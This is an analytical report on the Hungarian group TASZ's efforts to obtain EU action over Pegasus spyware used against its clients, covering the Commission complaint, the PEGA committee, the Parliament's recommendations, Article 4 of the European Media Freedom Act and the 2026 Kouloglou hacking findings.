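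TASZ responded that its complaint concerned a systemic failure to control the security services, not a breach of one person's data. It regretted that the Commission had not even examined whether EU law allows a member state to leave such surveillance without effective control. The criticism is fair, because the Commission's role is to act against states that break EU law, and individual complaints are one way it learns of systemic breaches. But TASZ had made its complaint easier to misunderstand by asking the Commission to investigate whether Hungary had violated Beauduin's own rights.

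The press freedom group CPJ reported in *Hungarian journalists targeted by spyware have little hope EU can help* (2022) that the Commission lacked the powers to hold member states to account over spyware. Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch liberal MEP who led the Parliament's work on the subject, thought the Commission was avoiding its duty to uphold EU law and described it as "hiding under the desk". The Commission was probably right that EU data protection law did not help Beauduin, but it could at least have asked Hungary questions about free movement.

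In February 2023 in 't Veld asked whether TASZ had considered complaining to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Ádám Remport replied that TASZ planned to but had not yet done so. It is unclear whether it ever did. The Ombudsman could have criticised how the Commission handled the complaint, but could not have forced it to act against Hungary.

### The hearing of two clients

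The European Parliament was more willing than the Commission to listen to TASZ but had less power to act. On 10 March 2022 it set up the PEGA committee to investigate breaches and poor administration of EU law in connection with Pegasus and similar spyware. The committee could hold hearings, request information and visit member states. It could not compel ministers to meet it or governments to open classified files, and many governments told it little beyond what was already public. Unlike the Commission, it could not take Hungary to court, and the Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself.

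TASZ had contact with MEPs before PEGA existed. Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch centre-right MEP who chaired PEGA, recalled that TASZ had raised Beauduin's case with the Parliament's civil liberties committee about a year before the PEGA hearing. He probably meant the session with surveillance victims on 1 February 2022, which Eszter Zalan reported for EUobserver.

On 16 February 2023 PEGA heard Dercsényi and Beauduin to prepare for its visit to Budapest. Dercsényi called himself a run-of-the-mill journalist with no confidential sources worth spying on. He thought he had most likely become a target by translating an article about a Syrian terrorism suspect. The article concluded that the Hungarian services had known the man was in the country. Dercsényi was angry that the services had also gained access to his former wife's conversations and photographs of his children. He expected TASZ to go to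 the Strasbourg Court "very soon", which suggests that it had not yet lodged an application for him.

Beauduin said that his arrest and detention had affected him much more than the spyware. Canadian officials visited him in detention, as he is also a Canadian citizen, but Belgian officials did not. The Belgian embassy later told him that the matter was more delicate for them because Hungary was a fellow member state. Nobody from Belgium contacted him about Pegasus either. TASZ assumed in its complaint that EU citizenship gave Beauduin extra protection in Hungary, but Hungary's EU membership seems to have made the Belgian government less willing to help him.

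### The mission to Budapest

Nine MEPs visited Budapest on 20 and 21 February. Justice Minister Judit Varga refused to meet them, citing the member states' exclusive competence for national security in a letter on 16 February (Telex, *Justice Minister Varga refuses to meet EP's PEGA Committee*, 2023). On 20 February she wrote on Facebook that PEGA's mandate was "dangerously exceeding" the EU's powers, that the Commission's own statements confirmed this, and that the government would not assist a left wing "funded by Soros-dollars" (Hungary Today, 2023). The Commission's reluctance to investigate had given the government an argument against the Parliament's inquiry. Lenaers, whose political group had once included Fidesz, called Varga's accusations ridiculous and said that national security was not a get-out-of-jail-free card.

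The MEPs met members of the Hungarian parliament's national security committee, though János Halász of Fidesz stayed away. István Simicskó, a former defence minister from Fidesz's smaller coalition partner, said that every country used such tools and that his committee had found nothing unlawful. He said he had first heard of Pegasus from press reports. Zoltán Sas, the committee's opposition chairman, said the committee had checked only whether the services had followed the correct procedure and met the deadlines, because the governing majority had voted down a deeper inquiry. He wanted judges to authorise surveillance. The European Parliament's mission report also attributes this view to Simicskó, which would be surprising for a government politician, but the report seems to attribute some statements to the wrong speaker.

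Attila Péterfalvi of NAIH again defended the surveillance as lawful and said that his staff had examined 93 or 95 cases. He insisted that they had checked both the paperwork and whether there was a real threat to national security. He also reportedly said that judges, not the justice minister, had authorised the surveillance of people named in the press. If that were true, much of TASZ's criticism of ministerial authorisation would not apply to the Pegasus cases. But according to PEGA's final report, NAIH had no power to investigate cases that judges had authorised, so Péterfalvi could not have cleared them. Tivadar Hüttl of TASZ told the MEPs that TASZ assumed the services had used Pegasus under the minister's authority.

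### TASZ's own evidence

TASZ gave its evidence in Budapest on the morning of 21 February, at a meeting that also included the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, Amnesty International and the lawyer Balázs Tóth. Remport later wrote for Media Defence that PEGA had invited TASZ to a hearing because TASZ knew best how the national security laws worked in practice. He was probably referring to this meeting.

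Dalma Dojcsák, TASZ's senior strategic director, told the MEPs that Hungarian law was so permissive that it "basically legalises every action" of the services. She said that journalists could not protect their sources, that surveillance of lawyers undermined the right to a fair trial, and that spying on opposition politicians gave the government an unfair advantage in elections. She wanted the EU to make reform of the surveillance law a condition of Hungary's access to EU funds, because she thought only money would persuade the government to change it.

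TASZ's representatives also described the remedies that had failed in Hungary and reported what the justice ministry had disclosed about surveillance requests, including that the requests did not describe the technology. The mission report attributes the passage about the ministry to András Lederer of the Helsinki Committee, but the passage credits TASZ with obtaining the information, and in 't Veld later attributed the point about technology to Hüttl. Remport added that parliament's national security committee had not invited TASZ's clients when it discussed their complaints. He also warned that a central database of security camera footage could be used for surveillance, though he admitted he could not prove that Hungary was moving in that direction.

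Tóth said that more than 30 people had applied to the Strasbourg Court, and Lenaers understood that they had done so in the summer of 2022. This is good evidence that the wider action TASZ and Tóth had planned for journalists and NGO members went ahead. The applicants had not received a substantive answer by the time of the meeting, which Dojcsák called normal.

### What reappears in PEGA's findings

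The mission report records what people said and makes no findings. PEGA's findings are in its final report, which it adopted in May 2023 by 30 votes to three with four abstentions, according to Agence Europe. The final report found "every indication" that Hungary had grossly abused spyware, called the national security explanation very unconvincing and described the surveillance law as one of the weakest in Europe.

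TASZ's influence is clearest in the passage on redress, which draws heavily on the group's website. The passage describes the disputes over which court had jurisdiction, the failed requests for data and the ombudsman's duty to investigate. It also contains mistakes. It says that TASZ submitted all 270 requests that the Constitution Protection Office had rejected, but 270 was the total number of requests the office had received. It also says that in 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected a motion about the six clients' requests, but the press photographer did not make his request until December of that year.

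The final report, citing the Budapest mission, also says that surveillance requests do not mention the type of technology. This information almost certainly came from TASZ. PEGA also took up part of the argument in Beauduin's complaint, stressing that his case crossed borders and affected an EU citizen's freedom of movement and right to work. It did not say that Hungary had discriminated against foreigners, and did not examine whether surveillance had deterred anyone from living there.

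TASZ deserves less credit for the broader findings. Panyi and Dercsényi also told MEPs that the justice minister had left authorisations to her state secretary, which the press had already reported. Amnesty also criticised NAIH, and the Strasbourg Court had ruled against Hungary over the lack of independent control. The finding that the surveillance was political had many sources, including Zoltán Varga, the owner of the news site 24.hu, and Panyi, who was a TASZ client but also spoke about his own work.

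PEGA saw no authorisation files, so it had to infer the motive. Some of the best evidence came from Panyi's phone. Amnesty found that attackers had hacked it repeatedly over seven months in 2019, including shortly after more than half of his requests to the government for comment on a story.

The findings on Hungary omit several of TASZ's other points, including the number of surveillance requests, the camera database and the proposal to make EU funds conditional on reform. Panyi had told the MEPs that the Commission's negotiations with Hungary over those funds did not cover surveillance.

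The findings did not oblige Hungary or the Commission to act. PEGA's recommendations were still largely unanswered in July 2026, according to TNW's *Pegasus hack of the EU’s own spyware investigator sparks calls*. By then, researchers had confirmed that someone had used Pegasus against a PEGA member, Stelios Kouloglou, in 2022 and 2023, but they did not know who was responsible.

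## Calls for EU rules on spyware and what came of them

TASZ has mostly asked the EU to use powers it already had. Its complaint for Beauduin relied on existing free movement rules, and the condition it wanted on Hungary's EU funds would not have needed a spyware law. TASZ's detailed proposals for new surveillance rules concern Hungarian law. Pressure for EU legislation on spyware came mainly from other campaigners and the European Parliament.

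### A ban or regulation

Remport and Vissy write that TASZ belongs to the PEGA Coalition and to European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil and human rights groups. EDRi wants the EU to ban spyware. In *PEGA Committee does not go all the way on spyware regulation* (2023), EDRi criticised the committee for accepting spyware under certain conditions. EDRi called for a ban again in *Brussels rocked by major spyware scandal*, after the media reported the hacking of phones belonging to MEPs who worked on defence.

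TASZ's own work suggests that it favours regulation. In their intervention in the Brejza case, TASZ, Data Rights, Homo Digitalis and Irídia asked for conditions on how states use spyware. The four groups may have done so because a human rights court is more likely to impose safeguards than to prohibit a technology, not because they oppose a ban. But in its proposals for Hungary, TASZ also assumes that the services will keep using intrusive tools.

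Euronews (2024) reported that in September 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups asked the Commission for both rules to curb spyware abuse and a ban on private companies making and selling spyware. It is unclear whether TASZ signed the request.

The Parliament proposed rights to information and redress, which the clients needed to find out who had watched them and why. A ban might have kept Pegasus off their phones, but it would not have entitled them to this information.

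### The Parliament's recommendation

On 15 June 2023 the full Parliament voted 411 to 97, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a recommendation to the Council and the Commission based on PEGA's work. The recommendation's preamble, published in Polish in the European Parliament's *Dochodzenie w sprawie wykorzystania oprogramowania Pegasus i równoważnego oprogramowania szpiegowskiego* (2023), goes further than PEGA's report by treating illegal, politically motivated use of Pegasus in Hungary as a fact.

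The European Parliament called on Hungary to comply with the Strasbourg Court's judgments and restore the independence of its judges and oversight bodies. It also asked Hungary to require a judge's permission before any use of spyware, investigate abuses credibly and give people meaningful remedies, according to its official summary, *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission*. TASZ had been asking for largely the same measures.

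The recommendation also proposed standards for the whole EU, which are described in detail in *Setting spyware standards after the Pegasus scandal* (Mildebrath, 2024), a briefing by the Parliament's research service. A judge would have to approve the use of spyware in advance, for a particular device or account and for a serious crime on a closed list. Any extension would need fresh approval.

Judges might still have approved the surveillance of TASZ's clients, because Hungarian judges have rarely refused such requests. But the service would have had to name a listed crime, which might have been difficult in the case of a photographer who had taken pictures of a minister on a yacht. Access to privileged data would also have required sufficient grounds and a judge's supervision. That would have mattered to Patócs, because Hungarian law applies the same conditions to lawyers and journalists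 as to everyone else.

The duty to notify would have made the most difference to the clients. It would have required the authorities to give specified details to the target and other people affected once the surveillance had ended. The clients would have received at least some of the information they have sought since 2021, and Dercsényi's former wife, who used the phone on the leaked list, might have as well.

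Another proposal would require a state that put another member state's citizen under surveillance to notify the citizen's country. In Beauduin's case, Belgium would have learned about the hacking from Hungary, though it might not have passed the information on.

The Parliament wanted redress for direct and indirect targets of surveillance and for people who only claimed that it had harmed them. MEPs noted in the preamble that victims have to prove an attack, but courts reject forensic evidence from independent experts and accept only evidence from the authorities, who may be responsible for the attack.

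The Parliament also wanted spyware to carry a marker that would let oversight bodies identify the authority using it. In Hungary, the marker might have identified only the Special Service for National Security, which operated Pegasus, and not the agency that requested the surveillance.

The Parliament wanted an EU technical laboratory to screen phones and do forensic research, according to EUbusiness (2023). It also wanted a certification scheme for forensic evidence, which could have made it harder for courts to dismiss independent findings. An EU fund would have helped victims with legal costs, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). The laboratory and the fund would have made less difference to the seven clients, who already had forensic evidence and TASZ's lawyers, than to other Hungarian targets who had neither.

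However, most of these standards would not automatically have applied to TASZ's clients. The Parliament limited them to law enforcement because the EU has little power over national security, and Hungary had used Pegasus under its national security rules. A common definition of national security was therefore the second most important proposal for the clients, after notification. Agence Europe reported that PEGA's draft was meant to set limits on the concept and give all member states a common basis for defining it.

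Mildebrath argues that national security could hardly include spying on political opponents, and that the Court of Justice could at least intervene when a government repeatedly and obviously misused the term. If TASZ is right about why the services watched its clients, a definition that excluded such spying could have brought their cases within the EU standards. But a court would first have to establish the services' motive, and the files that might reveal it are secret.

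Enforcement would also have been a problem. Mildebrath points out that victims cannot sue a member state's authorities directly before the Court of Justice. They have to persuade the Commission to act or a national court to refer questions of EU law. TASZ would have had to rely on the Commission, which had rejected Beauduin's complaint, or on the Hungarian courts.

### The Commission's response

A recommendation is not binding. The Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, but the Commission can refuse as long as it gives reasons.

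Five months later the Commission had still not formally replied. On 23 November 2023 the Parliament adopted a second non-binding text, the *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* (2023), by 425 votes to 108 with 23 abstentions. MEPs asked for a plan to prevent spyware abuse and for an assessment by 30 November of whether Hungary and four other states had met the conditions set in June.

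Mildebrath wrote in November 2024 that the Commission was reportedly working on minimum safeguards that would apply "irrespective of the purpose of the surveillance". Such safeguards could have covered national security operations, which the Parliament's standards mostly left out. It is unclear what became of this work, but it has not led to a proposed law.

Hungary did not act on the recommendation under Orbán. By Mildebrath's count, it had amended its National Security Act 27 times in eight years without carrying out any of the Parliament's recommendations for Hungary. The government had announced a bill for spring 2023 to correct the defects that the Strasbourg Court had identified, but the bill had not appeared by November 2024. The most recent amendment had extended integrity tests to almost all government employees.

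ARTICLE 19's *Letter to EU Institutions on the Paragon Case* (2025) notes that 18 EU member states had adopted a code of practice on commercial hacking tools under the Pall Mall Process, an initiative by France and the United Kingdom. The code is not binding, and the letter calls for EU action to complement it.

### Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act

The EU has one binding rule that deals directly with spyware, Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has restricted its use against journalists since August 2025. The Commission published the draft Act in September 2022, before the Parliament made its recommendation, so the Act is not a response to it.

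Article 4 forbids member states to install intrusive surveillance software on devices used by media outlets and their editorial staff. It also protects people who may know about confidential sources through a regular or professional relationship with those outlets or staff.

A state may make an exception only to investigate one of these people for a serious crime. The offence must either appear on the list used for European arrest warrants and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, or be another serious offence with a maximum of at least five years. A court or another independent and impartial authority must approve the spyware beforehand, or soon afterwards in urgent cases. The measure must be proportionate, and the state may not use spyware if a less intrusive method would be enough.

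These rules would have helped the four journalists if they had applied at the time of the hacking. After *Szabó and Vissy*, the justice minister could hardly have counted as an independent authority. The rules would also have undermined a government spokesman's suggestion, reported by CPJ, that the services might have monitored journalists because they suspected the journalists' sources of crimes or terrorist links. Under Article 4, suspicion of a source does not normally justify putting spyware on a journalist's phone.

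Patócs and Beauduin would probably have gained nothing from Article 4, which protects a lawyer or an activist only if they have the required relationship with a media outlet, as a lawyer who advises a newspaper about its sources might. Patócs had defended a man convicted of murder and Beauduin had protested about a university, and neither activity is enough to establish that relationship.

It is unclear whether Article 4 covers national security surveillance. Read literally, the article never allows spyware to be used against a journalist for national security alone, because its exceptions mention only crimes. Some governments wanted an explicit national security exemption during the negotiations. The final text has none, but it requires respect for the member states' responsibilities under the EU treaties. Hungary could argue that this clause leaves its security services free to act.

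TASZ could argue persuasively that Article 4, unlike the electronic privacy rules in *Privacy International*, is specifically about what states themselves do. An exemption for security services would also leave little of the prohibition because, as Mildebrath notes, the governments in the spyware scandal relied mainly on their intelligence laws. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

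The Spyware Coordination Group (2024), an alliance of civil society organisations, thinks the Act does not fully protect journalists and creates "sweeping legal grounds" for using spyware against them. The exceptions are broad, as the arrest warrant list has 32 categories, including fraud and computer crime. But for Hungarian journalists, approval by an independent body would still be better than approval by a minister.

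When the Act was a draft, CPJ thought it might let journalists complain to the Court of Justice. Journalists actually have to rely on it in a national court, which can refer questions to the Court of Justice. The Act does not apply retroactively to the hacking of TASZ's clients between 2018 and 2021. It could still help Panyi, who has asked the services about the past decade, if their files show they used spyware against him after August 2025.

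Orbán's government asked the Court of Justice in 2024 to annul the Act, arguing that the EU had exceeded its powers. The challenge did not suspend the Act. It is unclear whether the Court has ruled or whether Magyar's government has continued the case.

### The Kouloglou case and the 2026 campaign

On 3 July 2026 Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto, reported that attackers had infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and former MEP, with Pegasus around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023. He was a substitute member of the PEGA committee at the time. The first attack came shortly before PEGA presented its draft report, and the second came two weeks after its mission to Budapest. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short*, writes that the attackers could have obtained confidential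 documents and followed the committee's deliberations.

Citizen Lab did not say which NSO customer was responsible. According to the extracts in Amnesty International's *Device of MEP investigating spyware abuse found to be infected with spyware* (2026), the infections seem to have been active in both Greece and Belgium, so the customer probably had a licence covering several EU countries. Popa (2026) adds in *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* that an email address linked to the attack also appeared in an earlier campaign against journalists in Europe. None of this points specifically to Hungary. Like TASZ's clients, Kouloglou knows roughly when his phone was hacked but not who hacked it.

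The finding prompted a joint statement by civil society groups. The signatories asked the Commission to respond publicly to PEGA's recommendations, set out a plan for dealing with spyware and take action against states that broke EU law. They also asked member states to notify people who had been under surveillance and give them access to evidence. The signatories listed in Amnesty International's *Joint Statement* (2026) include EDRi, Data Rights, Homo Digitalis and Irídia, but not TASZ, which would benefit from all of these measures. The statement's five demands do not include a general ban on spyware, although EDRi supports one.

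The Commission had still not proposed a spyware law by 19 October, according to Panagiotopoulos. It had repeatedly pointed to existing EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not help TASZ's clients. When he asked about possible legislation, a spokesperson described only what the Commission was doing to protect its own staff. By his count, spyware operators had targeted at least 18 EU officials and 10 MEPs.

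In November 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a Green MEP who had served on PEGA, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done" by the Commission or the member states. She said governments were hiding behind national security to avoid transparency and new safeguards. Sophie in 't Veld called the Commission "weak and cowardly" and thought the situation had worsened because governments had learned that abuse had no consequences.

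Bricmont's verdict is fair for EU spyware legislation and for Hungary under Orbán, but too harsh on some other countries. By November 2024 Poland was drafting a law to tell people they had been under surveillance within a year after it ended. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator, although their sentences are suspended pending appeal. The Commission does not appear to have proposed any spyware legislation by early December.
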